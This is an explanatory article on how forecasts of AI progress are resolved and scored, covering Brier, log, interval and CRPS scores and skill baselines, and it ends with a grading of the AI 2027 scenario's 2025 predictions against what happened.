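# Grading past forecasts of AI progress, and whether the feedback improves later ones

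## What does it mean to grade an AI forecast?

Forecasts of AI progress are claims, each tied to a date, about what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will improve, and how much money or attention they will attract. They come from researchers, company leaders, sceptics, market analysts and hobbyist forecasters. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) lists some of their current forms, including probability distributions from experts, extrapolated test scores and projections of computing power. Grading a forecast means comparing it with a record of what happened, once its date has passed, and expressing the difference as a number or a verdict.

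Grading AI forecasts is a young practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, still lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast is resolved when someone has recorded the outcome under criteria written beforehand. Many of the best-known AI forecasts concern the 2030s or later, so for now graders work mostly on claims about 2025 and 2026.

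### The life of a question

Suppose that in January 2025 a forecasting site posts the question "Will an AI system score at least 80% on FixBench by 31 December 2025?" FixBench is an invented benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a marking scheme). It consists of 400 software bugs, and a system's score is the percentage it fixes. When the question opens, the best score is 52%, up from 30% a year earlier.

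That wording leaves open whether a system gets one try at each fault or five, whether a company's own announcement counts, and what happens if the benchmark's makers replace bad tasks in June. Resolution criteria settle such questions in advance. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, tells authors in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, name an authoritative source, think through edge cases and say what happens if the source stops publishing. It also recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitively whether the criteria came true? "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because two clairvoyants could see the same future and disagree on the answer. For FixBench, the question's author specifies that only first attempts count, the 400 original tasks stay fixed, and results are taken from a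 named public leaderboard.

Real forecasting questions have rules like these. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions about 2025 from 421 people. They excluded a reported score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 model on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, because it was a best-of-five result and engineers can't normally check their fixes against the hidden tests. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they limited the question to the 40 tasks it had in August 2024. In *The Economist asks* (2025), a question about AI adoption by US businesses, Good Judgment Open named the index that would decide the answer, gave the rate a year before the target month (40.1%), and directed readers to the downloadable data if rounding on the chart left any doubt.

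In the FixBench example, Ana gives Yes a 70% chance and Ben gives it 40%, and both may revise their forecasts until the question closes. In October a company announces a score of 84%, but its system had five tries per fault, so the question stays open. On 9 December another system repairs 81% of the faults at the first attempt, and the question resolves Yes. It could have resolved No only at the deadline. The forecasts are graded with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Ana scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.36. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

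Ben had added last year's gain of 22 points to the starting score, got 74%, and concluded that the score would fall a little short of 80%. The actual gain was 29 points, so perhaps he should expect faster progress next time. But one question isn't enough to tell good judgement from luck. Even if Ana's 70% was exactly right, there was a 30% chance that the answer would be No, and Ben would then have had the better score.

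Written criteria reduce the judgement needed to grade a forecast but don't eliminate it, and some questions are never scored. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question no longer holds. The 2025 survey faced this problem when OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate dangerous capabilities, in April of that year. Binksmith and his co-authors expected to mark the questions on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives no resolution for the persuasion question in the final results, but lists the weapons question as a Yes.

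### The forms a prediction takes

FixBench was a yes/no question, the easiest kind to grade. Most published predictions about AI take other forms, and a prediction's form determines how much of it a grader can assess.

| Form | Example | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no probability | 70% that a system reaches 80% on FixBench this year | The score on one question; calibration over many |
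| Point estimate | The best score will be 78% | The size and direction of the error |
| Interval | 80% sure that the score will land between 65% and 85% | Whether the true value fell inside, and how wide the interval was; coverage over many intervals |
| Arrival date | Even odds of a fully automated programmer by 2031 | Any probability placed on dates already past; the rest only after arrival |
| Scenario | A month-by-month story running to 2027 | Each dated claim, and the overall pace |
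| Loose public claim | "Programming will soon be unrecognisable" | Nothing, until somebody supplies a date and a threshold |

Calibration here means how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Coverage applies the same idea to intervals, so 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Width matters too, because an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the true percentage but is useless.

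Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) points out that when people give a single number as their "best prediction", they may be reporting a mean, a median or a most likely value, and that a grader who picks an error measure without knowing which can rank the wrong forecaster first. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily predictions of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and predicted the true mean each day, another always predicted 5, and a third always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster did best by a wide margin on squared error. On absolute error, the forecaster who always predicted 0.05 scored slightly better than the informed one, 0.96 to 0.97. On error measured relative to the forecast, the one who always predicted 5 did best.

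Forecasts of arrival dates pose a different problem, because grading them can require a long wait. Metaculus asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. The booster hadn't flown by the last date in the question's range, so the question resolved as "later than March 29, 2022". Forecasters who had bet on an early flight could lose points, but nobody could yet tell whether 2023 or 2026 was the better guess. Similarly, a median forecast of 2031 for an AI milestone can't be graded yet. But if the forecaster also gave a 30% chance of arrival before 2027, that probability can be graded by the start of 2027.

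Grading a loosely worded forecast is mostly a matter of deciding what its words mean. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, the parties could not settle it without an arbiter because they had never defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". The State of AI Report, an annual review, uses a coarser scale and marks its own predictions as hits, partials or misses. Its success rate is 48% if partials count as zero and 57% if they count as half a point.

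### The most likely course and the middle forecast

A scenario is a forecast told as a story, and it needs more care to grade than any other form. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in 2027. They did not expect every detail to come true. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems.

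He also explained why a writer cannot simply pick the likeliest event for each month. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the story will never include it, because in each month it is more likely not to happen. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such upheaval over two years is about 52%, so the story will be calmer than those two years are likely to be.

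The same gap appears with dates. A forecaster might give a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the remaining 46% spread thinly over later years. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the point by which arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Both summaries describe the forecast correctly, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone can slip by decades but cannot arrive before today.

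Readers of *AI 2027* confused its mode with a median. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 says that 2027 was the team's modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complains that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with newer median forecasts, which made the change in the group's views look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring that change from 2027 instead of 2028 overstates it by about a year.

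Under some error measures, such as absolute error, forecasters do best by stating their true median. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that no error measure does the same in general for the mode, the most likely value, even indirectly. When the answer is a whole number, such as a calendar year, essentially the only suitable score for the mode is hit or miss, according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021). So a grader who counts how many years a scenario's date was off is treating the date as a median, whether or not it was meant as one.

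### What people predict

Benchmark scores are the most common target for AI forecasts because they are public and new ones come out often. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and the score is the share solved. Scores from different dates may not be comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Epoch AI observes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills, are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, unlike research on millions of lines of code.

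A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares AI performance with how long the same tasks take skilled people. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the system works for two hours. The same system's 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate, so a grader can't use one to check a forecast of the other.

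Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. At an uplift of 2, programmers finish two days' work in one. Coding uplift usually exceeds the uplift to AI research as a whole, since researchers also wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. Uplift has to be estimated, and the estimates differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. A grader could mark a prediction of "2x by the end of 2026" right or wrong depending on which of these they believe.

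Annualised revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year, usually one month's revenue times twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is well above the revenue booked in that year. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $100 million in January to $210 million in December, the company books $1.86 billion for the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $2.52 billion.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *AI 2027* gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁷ for its fictional Agent-1, two hundred times as much as GPT-4. Graders often have to estimate the real figure. The AI Futures Project guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that no company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but said its uncertainty was extremely wide.

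Some forecasts give arrival dates for milestones, and those dates depend heavily on how the milestones are defined. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The definitions differ mainly in whether society must also put the machines to use. Some milestones would be hard to resolve even on the day they arrived. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The definition is clear, but the company may never face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer what it would do.

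### Three uses of a grade

People grade forecasts for three purposes: to rank forecasters, to correct a forecast that is still running, and to teach forecasters to do better.

Ranking forecasters requires a shared set of questions and a fair comparison group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 on the leaderboard for the 2025 survey. Many of those above him had answered after OpenAI announced o3, whose results already exceeded some forecasts for the following December. Among the 138 people who answered before the announcement, he came 8th.

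To correct its forecasts, the AI Futures Project writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then shifts the remaining forecast to match. It calls the speed a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. If a scenario has two years left and the multiplier is 0.5, the simplest correction is to expect those two years to take four. This works only if the scenario is right about the path events will take and the early pace continues.

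Teaching a forecaster means changing how they think. Someone may tell them only what happened (outcome feedback) or how accurate and well calibrated their forecasts have been over many questions (performance feedback). Metaculus says that steady quantitative feedback and regular practice can greatly improve accuracy. That may be true, but Metaculus has an interest in the claim because it provides such scores.

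Success at one of these does not establish the others. A forecaster can rank first on one-year forecasts and have no special insight into 2035. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the ranking gave no reason to prefer either group's date. The AI Futures Project noted that accurate benchmark forecasts would put the world on track for the respondents' median of 2030, but it qualified this with the word "naively". A group can also sensibly stretch a scenario's timeline when events run slower than predicted, and be no better at writing the next scenario. A forecaster whose scores improve from one year to the next may have learned something or may have drawn easier questions. Telling which requires a comparison with forecasters who answered the same questions and got no feedback.

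## Which scoring methods are sound?

Forecasters who know the scoring rule have a reason to give whichever answers score best, even if they don't believe them. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect no other answer to score better than the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Let S(P, Q) be the penalty that someone who believes Q expects after stating P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to 1950, when Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy first stated the property clearly in 1956.

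### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

In the FixBench example, Ana believed that Yes had a 70% chance. Call her belief p and the probability she states f. Her Brier score will be (1 − f)² if the answer is Yes and f² if it is No, so beforehand she expects a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain she is. The other term is zero when f = p and positive otherwise, so she does best to state what she believes.

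Now suppose the grader skips the squaring and uses absolute error, the plain gap between the probability and the outcome. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, work out what a forecaster should then expect:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p).

This is a straight line in f, so the best answer is at one end, either 0% or 100%. For any belief above 50%, the line slopes down, so the best answer is 100%.

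| Ana believes 70% and states | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Specialists can also misjudge whether a score is proper. Kučinskas and his co-authors at the Forecasting Research Institute work on ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast. They proposed a Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), because few readers know what a Brier score of 0.09 means. They wrote that the index must be strictly proper, like the Brier score, because it always improves when the Brier score does. A reader of the institute's post replied that on a single question the index equals 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points. Absolute error is not a proper score, and the institute acknowledged the mistake in an addendum dated 5 March 2026. The ForecastBench ranking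 was unaffected, because sorting by the average Brier score and sorting by its square root give the same order.

A platform can also undermine a proper scoring rule by how it applies it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, pointed out that Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few places, which gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities. An honest forecaster tends to finish near the top but not first, while someone who exaggerates will sometimes get lucky and win. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus changed its method in March 2024 and now divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

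Many questions about AI milestones take the form "Will this happen by 2030?" Like the FixBench question, they can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. If a platform averaged each person's score over only the days before resolution, a forecaster could exploit this by saying nearly 100% at the start, when only a Yes could end the question, and lowering the figure later. Metaculus prevents this by giving each day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date a score of zero and including those days in the average.

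### The log score, and what one event can tell

The other common rule for probabilities is the log score, −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, except on Metaculus, which leaves out the minus sign. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme forecasts more heavily when they are wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

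In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) gave a 2.3% chance to an AI milestone that later happened, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Their log scores are −ln 0.023 = 3.77 and −ln 0.086 = 2.45.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
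|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | 3.77 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | 2.45 | 0.09 |

The superforecasters' penalty is 14% larger than the experts' under the Brier score and 54% larger under the log score. But, as with Ana and Ben, one event isn't enough to tell which group judged better. Even if 8.6% was the right probability, there was a 91% chance that the event would not happen and the 2.3% forecast would score better. Over ten independent events, each with an 8.6% chance of happening and the same two forecasts, the 2.3% forecaster would have the better average Brier score 41% of the time. Over a hundred events, that would still happen 13% of the time.

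Real forecasters are rarely so consistent, but scoring them reliably still takes many forecasts. ForecastBench issues about 500 questions a fortnight, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Even so, its leaderboard leaves out new models until they have made 50 days of predictions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that a reliable estimate takes about that long.

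Two proper rules can also disagree about which forecaster is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data, as long as neither forecaster is perfect. Suppose five events all happen. Chloe gave 99% to four of them and 1% to the fifth, and Dev gave 55% to each. Lower is better for both scores. Chloe has the better Brier score, 0.196 to 0.203, but Dev has the better log score, 0.60 to 0.93, because the log score penalizes Chloe's one confident error so heavily. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants to reward good judgement about events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, many of which are consequential. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) call the log score "little robust" because it penalizes such errors so severely. For AI forecasts, the log score is much better than the Brier score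 at separating a forecaster who gave a breakthrough 2% from one who gave it 0.1%. But with only a few dozen resolved questions, one such event can decide the whole ranking, so a grader with that few should report both scores.

### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is a poor way to grade intervals, because a forecaster can always make them wider. The interval score deals with this by charging for width as well as for misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, whose journal version came out in 2007, show that it is proper. Written as a penalty for an interval from l to u with a stated chance of 1 − α of containing the true value, it is

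(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true value falls outside).

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10. In an invented example, a forecaster gives an 80% interval of $10 billion to $24 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the outcome as $30.4 billion. The interval is 14 wide and the outcome is 6.4 above it, so the score is 14 + 10 × 6.4 = 78. A wider interval of $8 billion to $35 billion contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 27. If revenue had been $16 billion, the narrower interval would have had the better (lower) score, 14 compared with 27.

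The multiplier gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their honest beliefs. Raising the top of the interval by $1 billion always loses one point, but avoids losing ten if the outcome lies above the new top. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks such an outcome is more than 10% likely. The best interval has 10% of the probability above it and, by the same reasoning, 10% below it, which leaves 80% inside.

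Gneiting and Raftery tested three ways of making 95% intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series that was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The first used the same interval every time, with a width of 5.45. The second adjusted its intervals to the true uncertainty at each step, and their average width was 4.00. The third had the narrowest average width, 3.79, because it shrank its interval to a single point when the series was hardest to predict. A grader who looked only at coverage and average width would have picked the third method. The second method had the best interval score, with a penalty of 9.55, compared with 10.64 for the third and 16.09 for the first.

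Some forecasters give a whole probability distribution for a quantity. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades it all at once:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a value of x or less, y is the true value, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared term is the Brier score on the question "Will the value be x or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to revenue of $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion, and the true value is $30.4 billion. Below 10, F is 0 and there is no penalty. Between 10 and 20, F is 1/3, which adds 10 × (1/3)² = 1.1. Between 20 and 30, F is 2/3, which adds 4.4, and between 30 and 30.4, F is 1, which adds 0.4. The total is about 6.0. Someone who predicted exactly $20 billion would score 10.4, because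 the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for being close. Gneiting and Raftery think it often should, and list this among the advantages of the CRPS. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that the CRPS gives better scores to outcomes near the middle of a forecast even if the forecaster thought them unlikely. It recommends always reporting the log score, which depends only on the probability given to what happened. In an extreme case, a forecaster gives a company a 50% chance of earning exactly $10 billion and a 50% chance of earning exactly $40 billion. The CRPS is 7.5 if the company earns either amount, but also if it earns $25 billion, which the forecaster had called impossible. The log score for $25 billion would be infinite. Still, most forecasts of a benchmark score have a single peak,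 and for those it seems right that a forecast centred on 79% should beat one centred on 60% when the answer is 81%.

### Quantities that grow exponentially

Revenue, training compute and time horizons have all grown exponentially, and scoring forecasts of them by absolute error penalizes overestimates more heavily. Suppose a quantity quadruples from 10 to 40. One forecaster expected 20 and another expected 80. Both were wrong by a factor of two, but the first has an absolute error of 20 and the second has an error of 40. Bosse and colleagues show that whenever two forecasters misjudge a growth rate by the same amount in opposite directions, the one who guessed too low gets the smaller absolute error. Grading AI revenue forecasts in dollars therefore favors people who expect slow growth.

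Scoring forecasts by the raw difference between prediction and outcome also lets the largest numbers dominate an average. Predicting $10 billion when the answer is $5 billion counts as a smaller error ($5 billion) than missing $60 billion by 10% ($6 billion), even though the first forecast was off by a factor of two.

Taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring them fixes this. Forecasts that are off by the same factor then have equal errors, and the error of a point forecast is the error in the average growth rate times the length of the period. On this scale the two revenue intervals score 3.24 and 1.48. The narrow one still does worse, but its penalty is 2.2 times the other's instead of 2.9 times. A proper score stays proper when logarithms are taken beforehand, whereas the Brier Index loses this property by transforming the score afterwards. When Bosse and colleagues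 regraded forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub this way, the ranking of the models changed, and missing the start of an upswing counted for more. The log score doesn't need this step, because changing the scale doesn't affect the difference between two forecasters' log scores. The case for taking logarithms is weaker for a benchmark percentage, which can't rise above 100.

### What a Brier score is made of

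An average Brier score mixes three things, and forecasters control only two of them. To separate them, a grader groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds how often the events in each group happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of events and the share of those events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and r, the share of all the events that happened. It is large when the forecaster has sorted likely events from unlikely ones. Base uncertainty is r(1 − r).

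Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 events, giving 80% to 40 of them, of which 28 happen, and 20% to the other 60, of which 12 happen. In total, 40 of the 100 events happen, so the base uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 20% forecasts are calibrated, but the events given 80% happen only 70% of the time, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004. Discrimination is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.06. The Brier score is 0.004 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.184.

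This forecaster did well mainly by separating likely events from unlikely ones, and the slight overconfidence barely affects the total score. That overconfidence could still matter to someone who used the forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good Brier score doesn't establish that the probabilities are reliable as stated, and people need reliable probabilities to weigh a risk against the cost of preventing it.

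Good calibration isn't enough either. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on each rainy day and 0% on each dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. A forecaster of AI progress could likewise be well calibrated by giving every question the same probability, equal to the usual rate of Yes answers, but those forecasts wouldn't show which events were more likely than others.

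### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Raw average scores are misleading when people answer different questions, because base uncertainty varies between questions. Someone who states the exact probability of events that are 95% likely will average a Brier score of 0.0475, while someone who does the same for events that are 60% likely will average 0.24. The second score is about five times the first, although both people forecast as well as anyone could on their questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) tested seven language models and found that the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. The 0.5% figure is shaky because it comes from only seven models, but the difference is very large.

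One remedy is to compare each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. A skill score does this by calculating

1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score),

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. In the example of 100 events, always saying 40% would have scored 0.24, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.184/0.24 = 0.23. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, although with the Brier score the benefit of cheating fades as the number of forecasts grows.

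The choice of baseline matters more in practice. Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same probability. This baseline is easy to beat. As of November 2023, the median score on yes/no questions was +17, where 0 matches the baseline and 100 is perfect. For AI progress, a baseline that continues the past trend is usually harder to beat. On FixBench, the trend predicted 74% and the actual score was 81%, so a forecaster who predicted 78% missed by 3 points, compared with 7 for the baseline.

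A grader can also compare forecasters with each other. Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and everybody else's on the same question, so the scores on each question add up to zero. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) takes each person's Brier score, subtracts the average for that question, and divides by how widely the scores on it varied. Such scores largely remove the benefit of picking easy questions, but an average forecaster will look good against weak competitors. *Scoring Rules*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, notes that scoring people against the community average also encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the community.

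Comparisons are hardest when two groups have no questions in common. ForecastBench adjusts for this by estimating each question's difficulty, subtracting that from the Brier score, and adding back the average difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison depends partly on extrapolation. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the objection is correct, since the adjusted scores are only as accurate as the difficulty estimates.

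### Hits, partials and misses

Most public predictions about AI come with no probability, so graders often just count how many came true. This is close to the zero–one score, which depends only on whether the outcome was the one the forecaster thought most likely. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes that score as proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts on the same side of 50% all get the same score. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs, but someone who believes 51% can say 99% without lowering it.

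A more serious problem is that people who choose their own predictions can choose safe ones. Suppose one analyst makes ten predictions that everybody considers 95% likely, and nine come true. Another names ten surprising developments and gives each a 30% chance when most people would say 5%, and three happen. A simple tally favors the first analyst. But the second analyst's Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the 0.27 that anyone saying 5% each time would have scored. The second analyst knew something other people didn't, while the first may not have. Partial credit adds another arbitrary choice, which is why the State of AI Report has two possible success rates.

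Tallies have a reasonable defence. Most readers understand "six out of ten" better than a log score of 0.6. More importantly, a company leader who says that AI will write most code within a year hasn't given a probability, and a grader who supplies one is partly grading their own guess. Leaving such claims ungraded would exempt some of the most influential forecasters. A grader can make a tally more informative by listing every claim, including the dull ones and the failures, and by fixing the rule for partial credit in advance. Noting next to each claim what one would have predicted from the past trend also lets readers see which hits the trend alone could explain.

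Scenarios raise the same difficulty, since most of their events have dates but no probabilities. A tally of which events happened on time treats an event that came a month late the same as one that never came. The AI Futures Project uses a pace multiplier to try to measure that difference.

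## How do AI 2027's predictions compare with what happened?

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* several times since publishing it in April 2025. In February 2026 it estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It raised the estimate to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. By these estimates, most of what the scenario predicted was happening more slowly than it said. But in November the group argued that AI's speedup of AI development, which the scenario's plot depends on, was five months ahead of the scenario.

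### What the scenario predicted

The scenario depends on AI helping to build better AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander described 2025 and 2026 as years of gradually improving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. So far, graders have been able to check only predictions about the gradual period.

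In AI 2027's scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents bungle tasks and few people use them. Specialised coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers hours or even days. In late 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its competitors, trains Agent-1, which is good at many things and "great at helping with AI research". It is also good at hacking and could help terrorists design biological weapons.

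AI 2027 titles its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation". In the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", China's leaders merge the country's AI projects and prioritise computing power. By the end of 2026 in the scenario, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and the uplift to AI software research has reached 1.9.

### From a story to a speed

To calculate a pace multiplier for one prediction, a grader needs the value when the scenario came out, the value it predicted for a later date, and the actual value on that date. The simplest version is the share of the predicted gain that took place:

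multiplier = (actual value − starting value) ÷ (predicted value − starting value).

The AI Futures Project's February post links to a spreadsheet for the calculations, so this formula illustrates the idea and may differ in places from the group's arithmetic. For SWE-bench Verified, the scenario started from a best score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so the multiplier is 2.5/13 = 0.19.

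Comparing the raw scores would hide most of this shortfall, because 74.5 is 88% of 85. Most of those 74.5 points had been reached before the forecast began, so the forecaster deserves no credit for them. Over such a short period, though, the multiplier is sensitive to small changes in the score. One more point on the benchmark would have raised it from 0.19 to 0.27. Still, the forecast was off by more than a few weeks, because the best score at the end of December was 81%, four points below the 85% predicted for mid-2025. Defects in the benchmark may also have held scores down.

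For quantities that grow exponentially, it makes more sense to compare how long the scenario and the world took to reach the same value. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The leading company in the story reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, while OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. OpenAI took three times as long, so the multiplier is roughly 0.33. When a quantity grows linearly, the two methods agree. For example, a score rising steadily from 72% to 85% passes 74.5% after 19% of the period, when it has made 19% of the gain.

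### The February 2026 grading

The first full grading used events up to the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project concluded that progress on its quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
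| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Uplift to AI software research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the group had first thought it was at the start |

Computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single training run.

The qualitative verdicts are harder to check. The group gave itself credit for predicting that personal assistants would struggle, because OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of the agent booking a trip, and few people adopted it. It also counted the rise of coding agents as a correct prediction. Anthropic's Claude Code had passed $500 million in annualised revenue by early September, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The clearest miss was the race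 between companies, which was much closer than AI 2027 predicted.

Some of these predictions were easy to get right. The scenario describes a company training its AI to follow a written specification, which the group acknowledges companies were already doing when it published. Others count as correct only on a generous reading. The group called its prediction about biological weapons "on track" because OpenAI had raised its risk rating to High and Anthropic had raised its own to a level called ASL-3. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that both were precautions. Anthropic had announced that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which is weaker than finding that its model could help someone build a weapon. The reader added that the underlying studies mostly concerned help for novices, and that there was much less evidence about laboratory work or experts.

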